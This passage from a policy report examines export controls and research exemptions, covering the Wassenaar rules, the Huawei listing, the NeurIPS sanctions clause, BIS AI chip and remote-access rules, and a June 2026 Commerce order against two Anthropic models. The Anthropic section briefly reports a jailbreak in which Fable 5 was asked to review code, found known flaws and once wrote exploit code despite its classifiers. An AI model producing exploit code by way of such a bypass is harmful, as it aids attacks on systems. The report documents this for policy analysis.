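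European Union countries began applying the control at the end of 2014. In the United States, BIS proposed its own version in May 2015 and received nearly 300 comments, many about legitimate security research. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. Its security staff exchanged information about flaws across borders every day, so even fast licensing would have been too slow.

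HP withdrew that autumn as sponsor of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrated attacks on mobile phones, because it found the licensing rules too complicated to handle during a live event. Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left working exploits out of his published thesis partly because of the Wassenaar control and partly because of university ethics rules. Nobody counted how many researchers reported fewer flaws.

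The United States never put the 2015 proposal into force. In early 2016 it decided to seek changes from the other Wassenaar members, who had to agree unanimously. That December, they did not accept an American request to remove the technology control. In December 2017, four years after the original decision, they added a note that the technology controls "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'."

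Both terms are defined by what people do and with whom. Vulnerability disclosure means finding a flaw, reporting it to the people or organizations responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it. A researcher in Poland can therefore send an exploit's details to an American software company without asking either government for permission, but she can't rely on the note if she sells them to a spyware firm.

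The note covers technology but not finished software or equipment. BIS created a license exception for those, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, when it adopted the controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022. The exception permits most sales of the controlled tools but excludes many government buyers in countries of concern to the United States. It also doesn't apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's permission.

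A similar note would help the student who waits 90 days for a model to be fixed, since she also wants to report something dangerous to the developer before making it public. The Wassenaar wording doesn't clearly cover her, because it exempts only the cybersecurity technology in those particular entries.

### Huawei's reviewers

On May 16, 2019, BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List. The listing required a license to send them any item "subject to the EAR," meaning covered by the Export Administration Regulations.

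Later that month, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many of the main journals in computing and electronics, told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or handle papers, though they could still submit papers and attend conferences. IEEE worried that an unpublished manuscript might contain controlled technology, in which case sending it to a reviewer at Huawei would be an export.

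Since 2016, the regulations have treated a manuscript sent to "domestic or foreign" reviewers as published information if the author intends to publish it. BIS also wrote that year that the regulations generally don't control services as such, so reviewing for a journal was not a problem either. IEEE presumably had good lawyers, but it also faced strict liability and a new, highly political listing.

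Chinese researchers protested at once. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals, and the China Computer Federation suspended its cooperation with part of the organization. Seventeen days after the listing, on June 2, IEEE lifted the limits and explained that the Commerce Department had clarified how the rules applied to its publications. The correction was quick because BIS only had to confirm what the existing text meant.

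### Engineers who write standards

The rules for standards-setting took longer to fix. Engineers from competing companies exchange technical proposals to agree on how phones, networks and other products will work together, and Huawei took part in many of these standards groups. The finished standard is normally public, but some meetings are open only to members, and a company may explain technology that never appears in the final text. American companies couldn't be sure that the exclusion for published information covered these conversations.

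BIS issued an advisory opinion in August 2019 that left many American engineers uncertain about what they could say in standards meetings. Some said less or stayed away, while Huawei's engineers could participate as before. This gave Huawei more influence over the standards that American products would have to follow, even though the control was meant to weaken the company. Republican senators complained to the administration about this in April 2020.

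In June 2020, 13 months after the listing, BIS permitted companies to release certain technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates without a license to revise or develop a standard in a standards organization. The technology had to be either not on the control list or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, the lightest category of control. The rule covered only Huawei and its affiliates, so releasing the same technology to another listed Chinese company at a standards meeting could still require a license.

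In September 2022, BIS extended the permission to everyone on the Entity List and added software and some encryption technology. It also stopped requiring that the work take place in a formal standards organization, and instead covered any "standards-related activity". In July 2024, it moved the permission out of its licensing rules, so qualifying releases were no longer subject to the regulations. It extended this treatment to some spacecraft technology that October.

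Under the current text, the technology or software must belong to one of the permitted categories, and the activity must concern a published standard or one that the participants intend to publish. BIS counts procedures for checking whether a product meets a standard as part of this activity. An American laboratory could therefore work with a listed Chinese company on a public standard for testing AI models, as long as it shared only lightly controlled technology. It couldn't use the provision to share the weights of a model that BIS had placed under stricter control.

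BIS took about a year to write an exemption for Huawei and more than three years to write a general one for the activity that had stopped. Companies that met other listed firms had the same problem from the beginning, but they had to wait for the general exemption.

### The NeurIPS sanctions clause

A similar dispute reached AI research in March 2026. A nonprofit foundation in California runs the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important conferences in the field. In its 2026 handbook, published on March 23, NeurIPS announced that US law prohibited it from providing services such as peer review and publishing to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions," and that it would therefore refuse their papers.

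The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool, which combines several lists, including the main list of blocked persons and a list of companies that the US government connects with China's military. This second list only stops Americans from trading the companies' securities and doesn't restrict reviewing their employees' papers. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a blog analysis that quotes the original clause, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were on the securities list.

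News reports often missed the difference. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* described the policy as effectively banning Huawei and SMIC because they were under US sanctions. Given the link in the handbook, researchers at those companies could reasonably have read the policy the same way.

The China Computer Federation called for a boycott on March 25. The next day, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to travel to the conference and announced that it would no longer count NeurIPS papers as representative achievements in its evaluations. It accused the organizers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges," according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). Some researchers outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National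 University of Singapore, refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

The organizers apologized on March 27, four days after the handbook appeared. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and denied ever meaning to go beyond its legal obligations. Under the new text, in *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses only blocked persons and anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with" one. Institutions on OFAC's other lists may submit. The clause still places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, so the organizers may not have checked the correction very carefully either.

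Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had explicitly tied submissions to sanctions for the first time. NeurIPS says the corrected policy matches its past practice and the policies of IEEE and the ACM, the main association of computer scientists. Both claims could be true if the conference had long followed the rule without putting it in the handbook.

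The exclusions for published and fundamental research didn't resolve NeurIPS's concern, because they are part of BIS's regulations and NeurIPS was worried about OFAC's. In 2004, OFAC ruled that journals, including IEEE's, could review and copyedit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba without asking permission. That ruling doesn't clearly cover an author whom OFAC has blocked by name, or whose employer it has blocked. The blog analysis finds no court ruling on whether peer review is a prohibited service. It mentions a 2024 settlement in which OFAC accepted that blocked people could speak at certain public conferences, but only under narrow conditions.

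In 2019, the Commerce Department told IEEE what the export rules meant, and other publishers could rely on the same reading. OFAC has given no comparable answer on the NeurIPS clause. The conference changed its policy on its own judgment, so it could change the policy again if OFAC became stricter. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested to The Transmitter that the organizers should at least disclose whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

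Chinese researchers had unusual power to get the clause corrected. According to the blog analysis, institutions in mainland China account for an estimated 12 to 15 percent of the papers NeurIPS accepts. The conference also needs their researchers to help review submissions, which numbered more than 21,500 in 2025. A few researchers at a blocked Iranian university could have stayed away without the organizers noticing, and the corrected policy still excludes them.

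The apology didn't end the dispute. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* reported in April 2026 that Chinese scientists still feared sudden exclusion from international conferences. But the boycott was evidently incomplete. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, and its organizing committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University.

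## What AI export rules have exempted so far

The exclusions for published information and fundamental research are much older than AI controls. BIS's own AI rules, which it has been writing and revising since January 2025, contain further exemptions, mostly based on how much computing power a customer gets and where it has its headquarters. None of the exemptions that BIS has highlighted is for safety research, so a safety research laboratory must qualify the same way as any other customer.

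### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2025 framework usually called the AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The Biden administration issued the rule in its last days, and it also required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere.

The control on weights applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold would take 30,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, a little over three months if training achieved 40 percent of each chip's peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Few models, if any, had used that much computing when the rule appeared. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights, since controlling them would have achieved little.

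For chips, BIS exempted small orders. It measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An exporter could send a recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, unless the recipient was from China or another country under a US arms embargo. In H100s, that comes to:

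*989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip*

*26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 chips a year*

In a fact sheet at the time, the White House estimated that most chip orders were below this level, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. A safety laboratory could therefore have used the exemption without proving that it did safety research.

The small-order exemption didn't cover model weights. A university group in Bangalore could have bought 1,000 H100s without a license, but a developer would have needed one to send the group the weights of one closed model above the threshold. A group at Oxford could have received those weights under another exception, which covered organizations headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, if they met certain conditions.

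A smuggler can exploit an exemption for small orders by setting up more than one recipient. A hundred shell companies that each ordered the maximum could have collected 170,000 H100s in a year. To stop this, BIS would have had to notice that the companies were connected, and without license applications it would have had less information.

Most exporters were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS abandoned it that week, so nobody found out how the exemptions would have worked in practice. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule's formal removal in November 2026 also eliminated several license exceptions but left one for chip manufacturing. The exemption for small orders therefore seems to be gone.

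### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that can't import advanced chips can rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to restrict this with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026.

An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign customers. Significant means more than 12 million TPP. The rule covers customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which BIS places in Country Group D:5. The group includes China and much smaller economies such as Lebanon.

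*12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s*

A data center with 759 H100s would exceed the limit. The number is lower for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 B200s would exceed it.

The threshold is low compared with what it takes to train the largest models, though 758 H100s would be a very large cluster for a university. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But BIS also worries about Chinese companies running advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them.

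A data center may need a license even after its chips arrive. For example, if a data center in Thailand starts out with local customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese ones, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. A data center that was already over the limit when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions."

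### Does the rule catch a university or a safety laboratory?

Whether an institution qualifies for an exemption depends mainly on where it has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security has used the same test for chip shipments since November 2023, and its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified in May that the test applies wherever the buyer is located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese.

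The test doesn't depend on the nationality of the people using the chips. A Chinese doctoral student at a British university can use the university's rented chips without adding to the 12 million TPP, because the customer is British. This is more generous than the deemed export rule, which depends on the student's nationality.

A Chinese university counts as a Chinese entity under the rule. BIS's summary refers to "companies," but its fuller explanation refers to any "entity," and nothing in either suggests that universities are exempt. The rule is harder to apply to joint projects because it covers computing power that a data center provides directly or indirectly "to or for" a Chinese entity. If a British university rents 800 H100s and lets a partner in Beijing log in to run its share of the experiments, the data center could be providing some of that power for the Beijing partner, but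 it is unclear how many of the 800 chips would count.

Under the same rule, exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. They don't need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must report such sales.

Here is how the rule would treat five customers that each want eight H100s, the number in a standard server:

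| Customer | Buying the chips | Renting them in a data center outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| British university | Normally no license | Doesn't count toward the 12 million TPP |
| Singaporean university | License | Doesn't count |
| Singapore office of a US company | No license, but the exporter reports the sale | Doesn't count |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | License | Counts |
| Chinese university | License | Counts |

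The AI Diffusion Rule would have let the Singaporean university buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Now it apparently needs a license to buy a single server. It can still rent chips, so the effect on its research may be small unless it needs them on its own premises, for example because it works with confidential data.

Exporters may also refuse sales that would still be legal. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't ship servers already on order. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects. Much of this is ordinary compliance, since most of these shipments now need a license that nobody has yet. But BIS exempted sales to American companies in those countries, and a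 complete halt would stop those sales too.

BIS does have reason to worry about diversion. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They point out that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the exports Taiwan reports sending to China. The comparison is imperfect because China counts imports by where they were made, while Taiwan counts exports by where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers that need no license, but the average price of the servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia suggests that many contain AI chips.

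### A small customer in a large data center

Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for the whole data center. A Chinese university that rents eight H100s might therefore not be safely below it, even though those chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 127,000, or 1 percent of the threshold. The firm advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves customers from China and the other listed countries.

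Suppose a Chinese internet company rents 755 H100s in a data center in Japan. Those chips add up to 11.95 million TPP, just under the limit. If a Chinese university then asks to rent eight more, the total becomes 12.07 million and the operator's next shipment of chips needs a license. At $2 per chip per hour, the university would pay about $140,000 a year and the internet company about $13 million, so the operator will turn away the university.

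BIS's explanation isn't entirely clear on this point. It describes access for "an entity," which could mean that each customer has its own limit of 12 million TPP. In that case, the limit wouldn't be a problem for the university. An unsure operator will probably use the stricter reading, since it could lose access to future chips if it makes a mistake.

Small data centers can still exceed the limit together, because BIS adds up those that are linked, meaning that they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. For example, three linked sites with 300 H100s each for Chinese customers have a total of 900, which is over the limit, though each site alone is well below it. Large cloud companies commonly link their sites this way, so a researcher would have more difficulty with them than with a small local provider.

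The university can't fix this by applying for a license itself, because the duty to get one falls on whoever ships or transfers the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case and could approve one for a data center that mostly serves universities, but only if someone in the chip business is willing to apply and wait.

Customers that BIS isn't trying to restrict also face more questions. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. A London safety laboratory set up as a charity has no owners in the usual sense and should pass easily, but a small safety company with a Chinese investor may have to explain who its shareholders are before it can rent a server, even though the investment doesn't change where the company is headquartered.

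It is also unclear how the rule applies to someone who uses a model without renting chips. A developer that runs its model on chips in a foreign data center to answer a Chinese customer's prompts arguably gives that customer indirect access to computing power. One researcher's prompts would use very little, but serving a popular model to many Chinese corporate customers could take more than 12 million TPP.

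### The exception for recommender systems

The rule has one exemption based on what the customer does with the chips. No license is necessary for "commercial recommender systems," which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS exempted these systems because, it says, they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption will probably benefit large Chinese internet companies most, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance.

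So BIS is willing to exempt a use, even for Chinese companies and even above 12 million TPP. It could also exempt safety research, but that would be harder to describe than a recommender system, which is a recognizable commercial product. Safety researchers run advanced models and sometimes train them to misbehave to study the result, which is close to what BIS wants to prevent. An operator that sees only how busy its chips are couldn't tell a safety experiment from ordinary model development.

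The exception might help small customers indirectly. Suppose Chinese customers rent 900 H100s in a data center and use 500 of them for recommender systems. If BIS counts all 900 toward the limit, there is no room for a university, but if it excludes those 500, the remaining 400 are well under the limit and there is room.

Laboratories can still ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a research exemption by commenting on the rule by January 19, 2027. But BIS may not be free to grant one by itself. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

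### Bills in Congress

The November rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A Chinese university could in principle rent chips in Virginia more easily than in Japan.

The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to close this gap by controlling remote access. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The bill mainly gives BIS a new power and leaves the details to regulation, so any exemption for research or safety testing would most likely have to come from BIS. If the bill becomes law and BIS uses the power broadly, foreign researchers could lose access to American data centers until BIS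 writes an exemption.

The bill hadn't become law by early December. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the Senate hasn't passed the bill by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. That would give safety researchers another chance to ask for a statutory exemption, which BIS couldn't withdraw.

### China's Announcement No. 48

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce also issued draft limits on exporting AI model weights and know-how, in Announcement No. 48. The announcement includes a registration requirement that is already in force.

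The final wording matters to foreign safety researchers because Chinese developers have published the weights of many strong models. A laboratory in London can download one, study how it works and publish the findings without asking anyone in China. This work can continue if the final limits exempt published weights, as the American rule of 2025 did. If developers need permission before they publish, the laboratory could keep studying the models it has already downloaded but might not get their successors. Limits on know-how could also make Chinese engineers more cautious about explaining their training methods to foreign colleagues.

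China's Ministry of Commerce has exempted research from an export control before. Its Announcement No. 62 of October 2025, which restricted rare-earth processing technology, exempted technology already in the public domain, basic scientific research and whatever an ordinary patent application requires. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has similar exclusions in its own regulations. The ministry suspended the announcement a month later under a trade truce with the United States, so the exemption had little time to work. Rare-earth technology is also a weak guide to AI, because companies rarely publish valuable industrial processes, whereas many Chinese AI developers reach their users by publishing model weights.

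## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by sending the company a private letter, whereas BIS published its November 2026 chip rule in full and invited comments on it. The letter took effect immediately and made no exception for allied governments or Anthropic's foreign staff. Over the next eighteen days, the department exempted a list of American organizations and then dropped the control.

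### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use its models to find and fix software flaws. About 200 organizations already had access to an older version, Mythos Preview.

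Anthropic was on bad terms with the government. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Soon after the release, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak," Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to apply for a license before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign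 person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States.

Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify one company that it needs a license for certain exports, without publishing a rule. The department had sent such letters fairly often to stop American firms from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. This one covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

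Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the trigger

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, but gave no details. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He connected the jailbreak with the "operability of a cyber weapon."

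Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. It says that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The statement doesn't say whether Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the release and had approved it.

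Anthropic then tested other models, and many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models and all eight succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can use. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

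Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but the result is easy for others to check, and nobody in the government seems to have disputed it. If the result is right, a Chinese intelligence service gained nothing from the reported jailbreak that it couldn't get in China. The comparison doesn't fully answer the government's concern, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, and a broader jailbreak of the public version could have exposed abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. No one had found such a jailbreak by June 30.

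Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, for the technical assessment. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how the earlier safeguards could have justified a worldwide ban, unless officials were relying on evidence they haven't released.

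### Britain asks for an exemption

The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore access for British people and companies. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical," in a report that Awesome Capital reposted as *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). Officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for the whole world than for one country.

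The refusal makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about the jailbreak, which works equally well in allied countries. But the letter's stated ground was diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. US export rules often treat allies more generously because they pose less risk of such diversion, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for model weights.

A national exemption would also have been hard to use, because Anthropic couldn't tell a British user from a Russian one any more easily than it could tell an American from a foreigner. It could perhaps have restored service to British companies and ministries it knew, but ordinary British users would have had to wait for identity checks.

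Other allies sought a different arrangement. At the G7 summit on June 17, President Emmanuel Macron of France led talks on giving access to "trusted partners," according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Union had just lost access to Mythos, which Anthropic had offered days earlier.

### Who kept the older model

Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, a cybersecurity firm, confirmed that they still had access to Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join Project Glasswing, but after the order Anthropic told the agency it could no longer have access.

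Techzine points out that the order didn't explicitly mention Mythos Preview. It's unclear whether the order covered the preview, because one passage named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 while the license requirement referred to "the Mythos or Fable models." If it did, Cisco needed a license to let foreign nationals on its staff use the preview. If it didn't, no export control stopped Anthropic from giving the preview to ENISA.

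Anthropic didn't explain how it decided. It may have let existing users keep their access and avoided adding new foreign ones while it negotiated with the Commerce Department. That would have been sensible for the company, but ENISA would then have lost access to a model it could still legally use.

### The list of June 26

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second, writing that Anthropic had made "significant progress" in addressing the risks and that he was satisfied with the safeguards for "certain trusted partners." Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a license to its own foreign employees, and to organizations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Anthropic described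 them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. On paper, this is who needed a license:

| User | Mythos 5, June 12–26 | Mythos 5, June 26–30 | Fable 5, June 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in the United States | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's foreign employee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Foreign employee of a listed organization | Yes | No | Yes |
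| Foreign employee of an unlisted US company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British company or ministry | Yes | Yes | Yes |

US citizens never needed a license, but they couldn't use Fable 5 either, because Anthropic had turned it off.

The list had two advantages. It let the Commerce Department approve more than 100 organizations at once, two weeks after imposing the control, while BIS takes about two months on average to process a single license application. It also removed the need to check nationality inside each organization. A listed bank could let a Brazilian security engineer use Mythos 5 on the same terms as her American colleagues. Otherwise, each organization would have had to sort its staff by citizenship, and Anthropic would have had to keep its own foreign researchers away from the model they were trying to fix. Rozenshtein had warned about this second problem on June 15.

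However, the provision covers "employees." A visiting researcher or a doctoral student on a scholarship may not count as an employee, so a listed university might still have had to check.

The Commerce Department didn't explain how it had chosen the organizations. Lutnick had considered "diversion risks," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). But companies that weren't on the list had no published test to meet and no procedure for joining or appealing. A small security firm that protects hospitals could have been as safe a user as a large firm on the list, but it would have had no way to prove it.

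All the organizations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Semafor had earlier reported US concern that one of Anthropic's foreign partners, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. That might explain why officials were careful with foreign organizations, but not why they left out every allied government. Oddly, a British engineer could use Mythos 5 when working for a listed American company but not when defending the British government's networks.

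Lutnick also reserved the right to add or remove organizations from the list "at any time." Even OFAC gave users of its suspended Iran licenses 15 days to wind down. On June 12, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented a customer suing the government. An organization that planned its security work around the annex could have lost the model just as quickly.

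### How the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconvenienced users somewhat.

On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. According to his letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department may bring back the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

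Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreign users. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organizations and was still coordinating with the government about the rest, including its international partners. By then, the June 12 letter no longer required a license for any of them, so the foreign partners were waiting for an approval that export law didn't require. Anthropic may have wanted to protect an agreement that was a few hours old.

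### Was access an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds for the June 12 letter. One is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

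Neither ground fits a worldwide ban very well. The regulation names particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter used it to require a license even for a user in Norway. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for this, though the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

The larger dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its servers and gets a reply. BIS's older opinions on cloud services, which were still on the bureau's website in June, imply that Anthropic doesn't, unless the reply contains controlled information. The Remote Access Security Act would also be largely unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

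To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the deemed export rule, which applies to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if nothing reveals the technology to the user.

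The department's best reply is probably that remote access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models, so it could hardly deny that remote access can transfer valuable capabilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that the deemed export rule leaves out compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from one to something like its source code. Distillation also takes a great many prompts, and the letter applied to a user's first one.

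Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a model's answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking tools. That would justify requiring a license for some answers. But the letter restricted the models themselves, even for harmless uses such as writing a cover letter. To defend such a broad ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

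The department would have had a stronger legal case for controlling the models' weights. Rozenshtein, who called the legal framework plausible before the letter's text was public, considers weights the clearest fit for export law. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers when customers used the models, so a control on them would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees. On access by ordinary users, the critics seem to have the better argument, though no court has decided the question.

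### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had a contract to use the model. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the judge to strike down the directive, arguing that it went beyond what the statutes allow.

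Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which the Berman Amendment protects. This was probably its weaker claim, since the letter didn't rely on IEEPA.

The government lifted the control a week after Legion sued. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms, so the government never had to defend its reading of the law. It could use the same reading again, and another short control could also end before a judge rules on it.

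### Questions from Congress

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

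Kessler partly answered this last question in July. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, because is-informed letters don't require formal agreement from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. That may be true of is-informed letters in general, but this one also relied on the emerging technology power, which was the power the House members had asked about.

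His answer also shows that imposing a control is much easier than getting permission under it. The Commerce Department imposed the license requirement worldwide without asking those three departments, though they could have reviewed an application from Anthropic to serve a single laboratory in Canada.

Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration again on August 3, more than seven weeks after the order. They asked what the public standards were for restricting a model, how a company could appeal, and how officials would avoid cutting off allies, critical infrastructure operators and foreign employees who pose no security risk. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese models.

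### Overcompliance or the only lawful course?

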